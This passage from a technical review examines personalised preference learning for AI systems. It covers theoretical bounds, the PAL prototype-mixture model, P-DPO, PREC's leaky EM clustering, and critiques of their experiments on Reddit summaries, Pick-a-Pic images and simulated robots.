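where $L$ measures how many different representations and vectors the model could have learned. The first term is the cost of fitting the short vector, and the second is the cost of having learned $\psi$ from $N$ earlier annotators. The constant $C'$ depends on how well the compared answers cover the kind of answers that a good policy would write. Unlike Theorem 3.4, this is a promise to one person, it has a square root instead of a fourth root, and it contains no label discrepancy. No prototype bias appears because the theorem assumes that the $q$ shared features can describe everyone's true preferences exactly. If they can't, a similar bias remains.

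For a person with five comparisons, though, the theorem offers little. It assumes that the new user has made as many comparisons as each earlier annotator. The proof also needs a sample large enough for its averages to be close to the true ones, and for a linear representation this takes roughly as many comparisons as there are raw features, which would be thousands in the example above. (Chen and colleagues prove a bound of their own for PAL's mixture weights.)

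Theorem 3.2 also assumes that the earlier annotators were diverse, meaning that their tastes differ in every direction the representation contains, not only in one or two. Their vectors form the columns of a matrix with $q$ rows and $N$ columns, whose $q$ singular values measure how far the vectors spread in each direction. The theorem assumes that the square of the smallest singular value grows in proportion to $N/q$.

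Suppose there are two features, length and formality, and 100 annotators. If 50 care only about length and 50 only about formality, with weights of 1, both squared singular values are 50, which equals $N/q$. If 99 care only about length and one only about formality, the smaller value drops to 1. If everyone values the two features in the same ratio, the smaller value is zero. The comparisons then provide information only about the combination of length and formality that everyone shares, which isn't enough to predict the preferences of a new user who wants formal but short answers. Choosing demographically varied annotators wouldn't help if they all had the same ratio.

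Without the diversity assumption, the paper still proves a bound for annotators in the training data, but the bound on any one annotator's loss no longer improves as more annotators join. If people came in $K$ types, with identical preferences within each type, their vectors would span at most $K$ dimensions, and the assumption would fail for any representation with more than $K$ dimensions. Theorem 3.4, which covers hard assignment, also relies on this assumption, so it may not apply even when hard assignment fits everyone perfectly.

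Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks how much diversity is needed, partly because some studies had found personalised models better than pooled ones while others had found no advantage. Kang uses the same structure of shared features and personal vectors, but measures only whether the model ranks each user's best answer first. The regret in one round is the reward the user misses when it doesn't. This measure requires less diversity, because tastes need to vary only in directions of the representation where an error could change some user's best answer.

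Kang proves that, when this condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. This learner refits its model after every choice and favours the answers it currently scores highest. When the condition fails, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang also shows that the condition holds if tastes are spread across every direction, which supports the intuition behind Park and colleagues' assumption.

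The claim that diversity is necessary is harder to assess. Kang assumes throughout that every user's best answer scores higher than the runner-up by some minimum margin. But the proof for the case where the diversity condition fails relies on two possible sets of preferences with almost the same scores but different best answers. If every best answer leads by a fixed margin, a small enough change in scores can't change which answer is best. Since Kang also assumes a closed and bounded set of models whose scores vary continuously, there may be few cases, if any, in which the diversity condition can fail. The paper's theorem for a fixed dataset derives its fast rate from these two assumptions alone, without the diversity condition.

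Kang's simulation had ten users, ten shared features and 400,000 rounds of feedback, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Total regret levelled off in all three runs. The last mistake came in round 102,781 in one run and in round 379,720 in another, where mistakes had become rare by that point. The simulated instance satisfied the diversity condition, and the paper reports no simulation that violates it. The theorems cover only a fixed set of users who all give feedback during learning. The condition doesn't apply to directions in which an error wouldn't change the best answer for any of these users, but a new user may care about those directions.

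### When an individual model overtakes the prototypes

None of these theorems gives a usable number of comparisons, because their constants are unknown, but a simplified calculation shows how this number depends on bias and variance. Suppose an individual model has no bias and 100 weights to learn, and its squared error after $m$ comparisons is $100/m$. The nearest prototype has a fixed squared error of 2, and the system always finds it. A mixture of five prototypes comes closer to the user, with a bias of 0.5, but estimating the mixture weights adds $5/m$ to its squared error.

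| Comparisons from the user | Individual model, $100/m$ | Nearest prototype, $2$ | Five-prototype mixture, $0.5+5/m$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.51 |

The individual model draws level with the nearest prototype when $100/m = 2$, at 50 comparisons. It draws level with the mixture when

$$\frac{100}{m} = 0.5 + \frac{5}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{95}{m} = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad m = 190$$

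Between 50 and 190 comparisons, the individual model beats hard assignment to the nearest prototype but not the mixture. Beyond 190, it beats both. The mixture overtakes hard assignment at the fourth comparison, since estimating its five weights takes few comparisons.

The crossing at 190 comparisons varies by person. It equals 95 divided by the mixture's bias, so a user with a bias of 0.1 would need 950 comparisons before an individual model beat the mixture, and a user with a bias of 2 would need only 48. If the mixture describes a user perfectly, an individual model never does as well. A service that switched everyone at the same point would keep its most unusual users on prototypes too long and move its most typical users too early.

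The variance figures are also too low. They would be about right if the user gave each answer a numerical score with a typical error of one point, and if the features were independent and on a common scale. But a comparison shows only which answer the user preferred. In the Bradley-Terry model, this makes the variance about four times as large even when the odds are even, which is when a comparison is most informative. With $400/m$ and $20/m$ in place of $100/m$ and $5/m$, the crossings move to 200 and 760. With 20 comparisons and 100 unknown weights, many different sets of weights fit the choices equally well, so the individual model's figure in the first row is only a rough guide. A hierarchical Bayes model would do better in that case because it pulls the weights towards the population average.

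### Tests on Reddit summaries

Both teams that have tried this clustering on real annotators used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which paid workers compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The dataset records which worker made each comparison.

Park and colleagues took the five busiest workers, used an equal share of 5,373 training comparisons from each, and divided the workers into two groups. They trained reward models based on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), and tested them on 1,238 further comparisons from each worker. With Llama 3, both the two-group model and the model with a vector for each worker differed significantly from the pooled model (p < 0.006). The researchers interpreted this as a gain from personalisation. The result held when training also adjusted the last 30% of the language model's layers. Freezing the whole language model and training only a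 final layer gave worse results, so the features of an off-the-shelf model were apparently not good enough to represent how these workers differed.

Each condition ran only three times, and the test involved the five people who needed grouping least. In the simple calculation above, a user with 5,373 comparisons would have an individual error of about 0.02, a hundredth of the nearest prototype's. The test comparisons came from the same five workers, so the experiment didn't measure how well any of the methods would work for a new user.

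*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* followed in January 2026, with more workers and a smaller language model, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The experiment used 21 of the 40 workers who appeared in both the training and test parts of the dataset. The researchers first trained a model that learned an embedding, a list of 16 numbers, for each worker. They used these embeddings to split the workers into two groups, then trained a reward model for each group on 70% of the data. The win rate is the share of the remaining comparisons where the model scored the preferred summary higher.

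| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Pooled, all 21 workers | 52.133% |
| Group 1 | 53.221% |
| Group 2 | 52.702% |

The gains are 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars. With 10,000 test comparisons, a group's win rate would have a standard error of 0.5 points. The paper also reports only one overall figure for the pooled model, so it is unclear whether that model did any worse on the same workers. One group's choices may simply be easier to predict. A bigger problem is that the pooled model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned almost nothing about which summaries people prefer, so beating it by a point shows little. The researchers call the work preliminary.

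The experiment also doesn't quite test Algorithm 3, which the paper presents as its method. Algorithm 3 puts a worker in the group whose reward model best explains their choices, but the experiment formed its groups from similarities between embeddings, before the group models existed. Those similarities were unstable. With embeddings of length 8, the paper lists pairs of workers with similarities from −0.88 to 0.80. With length 16, which was used for the reward models, the highest similarity it lists for the same 21 workers is 0.45. Random lists of 16 numbers would do about as well, since around seven of the 210 possible pairs of workers would reach 0.45 by chance.

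## PAL: each user as a mixture of prototypes

Under hard assignment, a worker halfway between two groups gets the model of only one of them. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, instead describes each user by mixture weights on a few prototypes, an approach that builds on a much older idea from psychology.

### The ideal point model

Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal point model in *Psychological Scaling without a Unit of Measurement* (1950). Every option is a point in a space, and every person has an ideal point in the same space, marking what they would like best. Offered two options, the person tends to choose the nearer one. If the options are at $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the ideal point is $a$, then

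$$P(1 \succ 2) = h\big(\|y_2-a\|^2-\|y_1-a\|^2\big)$$

where $h$ is any function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The more the two distances differ, the more predictable the choice is. If $h$ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry model with $-\|y-a\|^2$ as the score.

Suppose length is the only feature, measured in hundreds of words, and a person's ideal answer has 300 words. For answers of 200 and 500 words, the squared distances from the ideal are 1 and 4. The difference is 3, so the person picks the shorter answer 95% of the time. The person is indifferent between an answer of 200 words and one of 400. A simple weight on length can't describe this person, because it makes longer answers always better or always worse.

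Multiplying out the squares gives the first option's lead as

$$\|y_2\|^2-\|y_1\|^2+2\,(y_1-y_2)\cdot a$$

The first two terms are the same for everyone, and the ideal point appears only in the last term, where it is not squared. So if a person's ideal point is a weighted average of several prototypes, one answer's lead over another for that person is the same weighted average of its leads for the prototypes. For example, suppose the ideal length is 100 words for one prototype and 600 for another. The 200-word answer leads the 500-word answer by 15 for the first prototype and trails by 15 for the second. For a person with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the ideal length is 300 words and the lead is 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15 = 3, as before.

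For language models, the options are embeddings of answers. Chen and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the distance between two embeddings matches how different the answers seem to a reader. PAL therefore learns to map the embeddings into a new space, where distance should predict people's choices better.

### PAL-A and PAL-B

PAL comes in two versions. Both have $K$ prototypes shared by all users, and both give user $i$ mixture weights $w_{i1},\dots,w_{iK}$. In PAL-A, the prototypes are ideal points $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

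$$s_i(x,y) = -\,\|f(x,y)-f(a_i)\|^2, \qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k$$

where $f$ is the shared mapping. The paper calls the squared distance itself the reward, so a smaller reward is better there. The minus sign here keeps the usual rule that the higher score wins.

In PAL-B, the ideal depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function $g_k$ that turns a prompt into a direction, and an answer scores well if its own direction is similar:

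$$s_i(x,y) = f(y)\cdot z_i(x), \qquad z_i(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,g_k(x)$$

Both $f(y)$ and $g_k(x)$ have length one, so each product $f(y)\cdot g_k(x)$ is a cosine similarity. (The paper's formula for choices has the opposite sign here too, but this makes no practical difference because training can reverse the direction of $f$.) A user's score for an answer is the weighted average of $K$ scores, one from each prototype. If two prototypes always point in opposite directions, a user whose weight is split equally between them gets a score of zero for every answer, so the model gives each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

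A PAL-B prototype could favour short answers to factual questions and long responses to requests for stories. But a user's weights are the same for every prompt, so the model can't represent someone whose preferences match one prototype on cooking and another on politics, unless another prototype combines those preferences. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can take more engineering work to train well.

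### Training, and adding a new user

Training starts from random values for the mapping, the prototypes and every user's weights. Each step takes a small random batch of comparisons from different users, computes the scores with each user's current weights, and adjusts all three to reduce the prediction error. A softmax keeps each user's weights positive and summing to one. Unlike k-means and EM, PAL has no separate step that assigns users to groups.

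Every comparison helps train the mapping and the prototypes, while a user's weights are trained only on that user's choices. In the experiments on text, the weights had a learning rate 50 times that of the small networks that make up the mapping and the prototypes, to encourage exploration of different mixtures. The Tiny versions train only these small networks on top of a frozen language model, while the Large versions also train the language model.

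To adapt to a new user, PAL fits only that user's weights, which reduce to a single number when there are two prototypes. Suppose prototype A picks the longer answer 80% of the time and prototype B 30%, as in the earlier example. The longer answer's Bradley-Terry score is then 1.39 higher than the shorter answer's for A and 0.85 lower for B. PAL averages scores, not probabilities, so a user with equal weights has a score difference of 0.27 and a 57% chance of choosing the longer answer. Averaging the probabilities would give 55%.

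If a new user picks the longer answer in three of five comparisons, the best-fitting weight on A is 0.56. If they pick it in only two, the weight is 0.20. If the user's true rate of picking the longer answer is 60%, the weight has a standard error of about 0.41 after five comparisons and 0.09 after 100. Five comparisons therefore leave even a single weight very uncertain when the user's choices are this noisy.

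Before a new user gives any feedback, PAL can use the average of the seen users' weights. Chen and colleagues compare this with Netflix's recommendations for new accounts. If 70% of seen users match A and 30% match B, the average weight on A is 0.7, and the model predicts that a new user will choose the longer answer 67% of the time. Every new user gets that prediction, including those who match B, so at this stage PAL works much like a pooled model. In the experiments, fitting for new users started from random weights instead.

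### The predecessor, P-RLHF

A few months before PAL, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called P-RLHF. Its main version, P-DPO, is a personalised form of DPO. It gives each user an embedding and places it in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. Training updates the language model and the embeddings together.

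In the individual version, a user's embedding is a generic embedding $e_0$, shared by everyone, plus a personal offset. In the cluster version it is

$$e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,v_k$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are shared cluster centres. This closely resembles PAL's mixture, except that the weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. Li and colleagues describe it as a low-rank approximation of a full table of user embeddings, an idea that later methods apply to rewards without forming groups.

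A new user gets the generic embedding. The training loss has two parts, one that uses each user's own embedding and one that treats every comparison as coming from an unknown user. Without the second part, accuracy on new users fluctuated widely during training. The model can also use a new user's written description of their preferences, if there is one, but it doesn't learn from the new user's comparisons. The cluster version could probably have fitted weights for a new user while keeping its centres fixed, as PAL does, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

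One test of P-DPO used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o role-played each user and compared P-DPO's answers with those of an ordinary DPO model given the same written information about the user. The individual version won 64% of the time, and the cluster version won 62% with 10 clusters and 66% with 100. The test had only 76 samples from 20 people, so these differences are well within the margin of error. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two evenly matched models could each score above 50%.

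### What the two theorems cover

Chen and colleagues prove one bound for seen users and one for unseen users. Both are for PAL-A with a linear mapping, and both limit the excess error, the expected loss of the fitted model minus that of the best model of the same form. Let $D$ be the length of the embeddings, $N$ the number of seen users and $m$ the number of comparisons per user. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for seen users is

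$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}}$$

The numerator is roughly the number of parameters the model has to learn: a $D\times D$ matrix for the mapping, $K$ prototypes with $D$ numbers each, and $K$ weights for each of the $N$ users. The denominator is the total number of comparisons. If $N$ is at least about $D^2$, the shared parts add so few parameters per user that the bound becomes $\sqrt{K/m}$. The number of comparisons needed from each user is then proportional to $K$.

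Canal, Mason and colleagues studied the same model without prototypes in *One for All* (2022), giving each user a separate ideal point with $D$ coordinates. Their bound has $DN$ in place of $KN$, so the number of comparisons per user grows in proportion to $D$. With five prototypes and embeddings of 768 numbers, a size used in one of the PAL experiments, prototypes reduce the comparisons per user by a factor of about 150. But a reduction that large requires about $768^2$, or 590,000, seen users.

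For unseen users, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The first term is the error from learning the mapping and prototypes from a limited sample of people. More comparisons from the same people don't reduce it, because they give no information about anyone else. The second term is the error from fitting the new user's weights.

The first term is very large in practice. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. With embeddings of 768 numbers and two prototypes, the first term falls below 1 only with more than about 593,000 seen users, even without the constant in front of it. The theorem also assumes that every compared item comes from a uniform distribution over a sphere, but real answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other. The $\sqrt{K/m}$ term supports the idea that a new user's few weights take little data to learn, but the full bound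 can't explain results from experiments with ten seen users.

The bound is an average over new users, and it compares the fitted model with the best possible $K$-prototype model, including the best possible weights for each user. The actual error is therefore

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{loss of the best } K\text{-prototype model} + \text{excess error}$$

and the theorem limits only the second part. Prototype bias is in the first part, along with any noise in people's choices. If two prototypes describe a population badly, the excess error can be close to zero while the predictions remain poor. Adding prototypes reduces the bias, but the bound on the excess error grows.

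One of the paper's simulations illustrates how large the first part can be. Chen and colleagues created 100 users, each located at one of three true prototypes in a two-dimensional space, and gave each user 100 noiseless comparisons. PAL-A predicted 72.2% of choices correctly with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. With two, it put one near a true prototype and the other about halfway between the remaining two. Users in those two groups therefore shared a prototype that matched neither group, and more comparisons wouldn't have fixed this.

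Extra prototypes can also reduce accuracy when there is little data. In other simulations, Chen and colleagues found that learning diverse preferences could reduce accuracy if each seen user had given too few comparisons. They also ran experiments with synthetic users who each had one of up to six personas, such as an interest in art or in maths. Accuracy on seen users approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of personas, but new users needed more comparisons as the number of prototypes increased.

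### Summaries with rebuilt labels

The main test of PAL on text used the Reddit TL;DR summaries, with labels based on length instead of the workers' actual choices. Li and colleagues had relabelled the comparisons of the ten busiest workers so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. Chen and colleagues trained PAL on this data. For unseen users, they took 31 other workers with at least 100 comparisons each and relabelled their comparisons in the same way, with 70% of the workers preferring longer summaries.

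The table gives accuracy in per cent. PAL fitted each unseen user's weights to ten comparisons. The other methods used none.

| Model | Prototypes or clusters | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary DPO (pooled) | – | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, individual | – | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| P-DPO, cluster | 2 | 72.8 | 55.0 |
| P-DPO, cluster | 5 | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| PAL-B-Large | 1 | 60.0 | – |
| PAL-B-Large | 2 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
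| PAL-A-Large | 2 | 90.0 | 73.4 |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 2 | 79.5 | 74.9 |
| PAL-A-Tiny | 2 | 52.9 | 50.1 |

The best evidence for prototypes comes from the two PAL-B-Large rows, where adding a second prototype raised accuracy on seen users from 60.0% to 92.8% with the same underlying language model. PAL-B-Large also did slightly better on seen users than individual P-DPO, although it had about 350 million parameters to P-DPO's 6.7 billion.

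On unseen users, PAL-B-Large beat individual P-DPO by 36 points, but PAL had ten choices from each new user, while P-DPO treated them all generically. The P-DPO figures also come from Li and colleagues' paper, which used a different set of unseen workers. The result shows that using a new user's choices is much better than ignoring them, as expected when users have opposite preferences. It doesn't show that PAL learns better from ten comparisons than another few-shot method would.

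The task was also unusually easy for prototypes. The relabelled users were of exactly two types and always chose according to type, so two prototypes could describe everyone perfectly. A single comparison between summaries of different lengths reveals a user's type, so a program that checked whether the user chose the longer or shorter summary, and then always predicted the same choice, would be right almost every time. Raising the number of comparisons per new user from 10 to 100 barely changed PAL-B-Large's accuracy, from 91.6% to 92.0%.

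Always predicting the longer summary would beat the pooled models. Going by Li and colleagues' counts, this simple rule would be right for about 68% of the seen workers' test comparisons and 64% of the unseen workers'. Ordinary DPO scored 59% and 55%, and PAL with one prototype scored 60% on the seen workers. These models had not fully learned even the majority's simple preference for longer summaries, so part of PAL's lead over them is probably unrelated to personalisation.

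The rebuilt labels also led P-DPO to write empty summaries for the three workers who always preferred shorter ones, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible answer for someone who always prefers the shorter one. This does follow from the labels, but real readers don't want empty summaries.

The weaker PAL versions show how much depends on the shared mapping. PAL-A-Tiny was close to guessing with frozen features from the language model OPT-350M, but reached 73.0% on seen users with features from DistilBERT, which may produce better sentence embeddings. PAL-A-Large fell from 90.0% on seen users to 73.4% on unseen ones, and reached only 74.4% with 100 comparisons. A shortage of comparisons can't be the main reason for this gap, because there was only one number to fit. Chen and colleagues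 don't explain it.

By contrast, adding prototypes barely changed accuracy in an earlier experiment. For their June 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues trained PAL-A on another trimmed version of the dataset, and they don't mention replacing the labels. Accuracy on seen users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. It was almost the same for unseen users, who got the average weights of seen users. The workers may have had similar preferences, since the original project had kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers. Or the small network on frozen embeddings may have been too weak to detect their differences.

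### Images with and without added differences

Pick-a-Pic is a dataset of over 500,000 comparisons in which people chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues used PAL-B-Tiny with a single prototype, which makes it a pooled model. It has 6.3 million trained parameters and scored 71.1% on the first version of the dataset, while PickScore, which has 986 million, scored 71.9%. On the second version's test set, excluding examples that overlapped with PickScore's training data, PAL scored 70.5% and PickScore scored 68.0%.

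One prototype was therefore enough to compete with the best existing model. This result shows that PAL scores images efficiently, but the paper reports no test of whether more prototypes would have helped. The researchers chose one because Pick-a-Pic's instructions left little room for personal taste. Different people judged 12,487 of the same image pairs and disagreed on only 701, an agreement rate of 94%. If those pairs are typical and had two judges each, a perfect pooled model could score about 97%. In that case, most of PAL's errors on this dataset must come from misjudging images, and better personalisation would fix very few of them.

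To test personalisation on images, the researchers built the Pick-a-Filter dataset, which assigns Pick-a-Pic users to two groups, one that likes blue tones and one that likes red. In some image pairs, they applied a colour filter to either the image the user had chosen or the one the user had rejected, so that the colours matched the group's assigned taste.

When they did this to every pair, PAL with more than one prototype scored 95.2%, against 75.4% for the pooled version. A blue tint makes one group more likely to prefer an image and the other less likely, so a model without information about the user's group gets little help from colour and has to rely on the image itself. The pooled model's score is only slightly above the 71% that PAL scored on the unfiltered images. The test shows that PAL can find two opposite preferences in a large dataset without labels showing which users hold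 which. Some users in this dataset were also set aside as unseen, but the paper reports results only for seen ones.

### Users outside the convex hull

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't properly describe a new user who falls outside the convex hull of its prototypes. The hull is the set of all their mixtures, which is a line segment for two prototypes and a triangle for three that aren't in a line.

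For example, suppose the space has two dimensions, length and formality, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and the mapping leaves the space unchanged. The three prototypes are short and casual at (0, 0), long and casual at (4, 0), and short and formal at (0, 4). A user whose ideal is (1, 1) is inside the triangle, and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 reproduce that ideal exactly. A user who wants long, formal answers has an ideal of (4, 4), which is outside the triangle. The nearest mixture is (2, 2), halfway between the second and third prototypes and 2.8 away from the user's ideal.

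Now this user compares an answer at (4, 4) with one at (1, 1). The first is exactly what they want, and the second is at a squared distance of 18, so they will almost certainly pick the first. But all three prototypes prefer the second:

| Prototype | Squared distance to (4, 4) | Squared distance to (1, 1) | Lead of the answer at (1, 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0), short and casual | 32 | 2 | 30 |
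| (4, 0), long and casual | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| (0, 4), short and formal | 16 | 10 | 6 |

A mixture's lead is a weighted average of the prototypes' leads, so no choice of weights can bring it below 6. With the logistic function, the model gives the answer at (1, 1) at least a 99.7% chance of being chosen, even after the user has chosen the other kind of answer a thousand times. Whenever all the prototypes prefer the same answer in a pair, PAL-B and PAL-A with a linear mapping cannot predict that a user will prefer the other. PAL-A with a neural network mapping can bend the region that mixtures occupy, but each user still has only $K-1$ free numbers.

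If negative weights were allowed, as in the cluster version of P-RLHF, weights of −1, 1 and 1 would describe this user exactly, since they sum to one and give (4, 4). But with only a few comparisons, unrestricted weights can also produce extreme ideals that the user doesn't have. Keeping the weights positive prevents this but leaves some prototype bias for unusual people.

The limit is less strict than the one on marketing segments, because PAL's prototypes don't have to be averages of their members. If some seen users had wanted long, formal answers, training could have moved the prototypes outwards until the triangle included those users. New users are most likely to fall outside the triangle if their tastes were rare or absent among the seen users.

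People can also differ in a direction that the prototypes don't cover. In the experiment on summaries, PAL had two prototypes in a space of 512 dimensions, so for each prompt it could place users only along a single line segment. This was enough when users differed only in their preferences about length. A reader who also cared about tone might match the middle of the segment on length but still be far from the segment because of tone.

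Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes over time as new kinds of users arrive, but leave this to future work. A fourth prototype at (4, 4) would solve the problem in the example, though the system would first have to detect that its predictions for this user kept failing. These experiments don't show how often real users fall outside the hull. The simulated users were all inside it by design, and the relabelled workers had only two different tastes, so stronger evidence has to come from later tests on people who judged real chats.

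## PREC: grouping users while their reward models are learned

The January 2026 experiment on Reddit workers learned an embedding for each worker and then split the workers into groups. PREC, which Taehyung Kim and colleagues introduced in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026), does both at once. Its users judge simulated robots instead of text, but the grouping step doesn't depend on this difference.

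### Why fitting users first goes wrong

A model fitted to one user with few labels is mostly noise, and that noise carries over into any later clustering. If two users both fit prototype A from the earlier example, the difference between their observed rates after five comparisons each has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is half the true distance between A (80%) and B (30%).

Users with the same preferences can also look different because they labeled different clips. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a walking robot to be stable and fast, and each has true weights of 2 for stability and 2 for speed. Ana labels clips that differ only in stability, and Ben labels clips that differ only in speed. Models fitted separately, with the usual penalty on large weights, will give Ana weights of roughly 2 and 0 and Ben roughly 0 and 2. Ana and Ben then seem to have nothing in common,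 although one model with weights of 2 and 2 would explain both sets of labels. A joint method can find that model because it scores a group by how well a single model explains all its members' labels.

### One encoder, several decoders and a leak

PREC is meant for companies that can't afford a separate policy for every customer. In the United States, for example, powered leg exoskeletons are medical devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation, so each extra policy is expensive.

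Users watch short clips of a robot and label each one good or bad. There is no second clip to compare, so PREC applies the logistic function to a single score instead of a difference between two. For group $k$, the probability that a clip $\tau$ of $T$ steps gets a good label is

$$P_k(\text{good}\mid\tau)=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_k\big(f(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is its action. The encoder $f$ is the same for everyone and turns each state and action into 128 numbers. The decoder $h_k$ belongs to group $k$ and turns those numbers into a reward.

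The encoder learns without labels, by predicting how the robot's state will change at the next step, so it can use every user's clips and mistaken labels can't affect it. It then stays frozen while the decoders learn from the labels. However, features useful for predicting movement may miss something people care about. Park and colleagues had a similar problem with summaries, where a frozen language model gave worse results than one that was updated during training.

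The decoders and groups are fitted by EM. Let $L_{ik}$ be the probability of all of user $i$'s labels under decoder $k$, and let $\rho_k$ be the assumed share of users in group $k$. The first step calculates the probability of each group and picks the most probable one:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{j}\rho_j L_{ij}},\qquad \hat z_i=\arg\max_k \gamma_{ik}$$

The second step trains each decoder on everyone's labels, with the weights

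$$\omega_{ik}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k=\hat z_i\\ \nu & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues set the leak $\nu$ to 0.05 and ran eight rounds. With a leak of zero, this would be hard assignment.

Suppose three users each label ten clips of a fast robot, and each decoder is a single number, the chance that a user labels a clip good. Decoder A starts at 70% and decoder B at 40%, and the two groups are equally common.

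| User | Good labels | Probability of A | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 99% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 86% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 1 |

Decoder A moves to 16/20.5, or 78%. Decoder B has 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 good labels out of a weighted total of 11, so it moves to 7%. Without the leak, B would move to 0%, and a single good label would then rule a user out of group B. A fourth user with one good label in ten would therefore join A despite resembling user 3. With B at 7%, this user joins B. A real decoder wouldn't reach exactly 0% in PREC's three passes over the data per round, but a very small group moves it closer to 0%.

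The leak disadvantages unusual people. With 30 users who give equally many labels, a group of 15 gets about 5% of its training weight from outsiders, but a group of one gets 59%, so its decoder learns its only member's taste mostly from other people's labels. The problem grows with the number of users. Among 1,000 users, outsiders would supply 83% of the weight for a group of ten, so a larger service would need a smaller leak.

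Kim and colleagues prove that a round of leaky EM never worsens one overall measure of fit if the assumed group sizes stay fixed and each training step improves the decoders. The measure therefore converges, but the groups may still be a poor local solution, as with ordinary EM.

### How well the groups matched the users

The first test used 30 scripted users, which are programs that label clips by a fixed rule. Each user had three weights, summing to one, for features such as stability and keeping to a target speed. It labelled a clip good if the clip's weighted score was above 0.5. Each user labelled 50 clips, and the researchers repeated the test with four simulated robots.

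They measured the groups with the silhouette score. For each user, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of the same group and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The user's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over users. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means that the user is on the border between two groups, and a negative score means that another group is closer. The distances here were between the users' true weights, which PREC never had access to.

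| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Weights on the true features fitted to each user, then k-means | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Average true features of good minus bad clips, then k-means | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| K-means on the clips users liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| A separate network for each user, then clustering | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
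| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

Separate networks did badly, as expected with 50 labels each. The second and third methods had an unfair advantage because they were given the three features that the scripts used to produce the labels. With two groups, this made them almost as good as PREC, and slightly better on the Walker2d robot. With five groups, PREC scored twice as high as any alternative.

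Joint fitting may not explain the whole difference. PREC also had its pretrained encoder, and none of the alternatives combined that encoder with clustering afterwards. The score also penalises unnecessary splits. Some of the test populations had only two or three clumps of users, and dividing such a population into five groups separates people who are close together. K-means normally fills all five groups, while PREC's assignment step can leave one empty, which would improve its score on these populations.

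### Robots that suit their users

To test whether the groups led to robots that suit people, Kim and colleagues trained one policy per group and measured each user's utility, the user's own score for the robot's behaviour under that policy. Each of the 30 users gave 50 labels for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. The researchers reported the average utility, the average for the worst-off 30% (nine users), and the geometric mean, which falls when utilities are unequal.

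The PREC paper reports that, without noise, PREC with three or five groups had the highest values on all three measures for all four robots. The alternatives included a pooled model, individual models and VPL, a method that describes each user by a short list of numbers. But the results appear only as plots from three random populations, and the caption makes the weaker claim that PREC is "near-best" in most cases.

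The researchers then added noise that altered 16% or 28% of the labels, for example by flipping or removing them, and PREC largely kept its lead. At 28%, about 14 of a user's 50 labels are altered. An individual model has only those 50 labels to learn from, while a group of ten users has 500, so random mistakes partly cancel out in the group.

Removing parts of PREC had a much larger effect on Walker2d than on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, average utility for the worst-off 30% was 0.481 with the full method, 0.425 without the encoder, 0.364 without the leak and 0.188 without either. On HalfCheetah, all four versions were between 0.545 and 0.574. Kim and colleagues say the version without either part was the weakest, but on Hopper it beat the version that lacked only the encoder, by 0.564 to 0.510. The figures for Ant also appear to contain a mistake. The version without either part has a geometric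 mean of 0.421 and an ordinary mean of 0.413, but a geometric mean of non-negative numbers can't be higher than their ordinary mean.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500 on Hopper. They report that PREC did much better than both the pooled and individual models with 10 to 50 labels. The individual models kept improving as labels were added, and with 500 they had the highest average utility and geometric mean. This matches the earlier calculation, in which an individual model outperforms prototypes once a user has given enough data.

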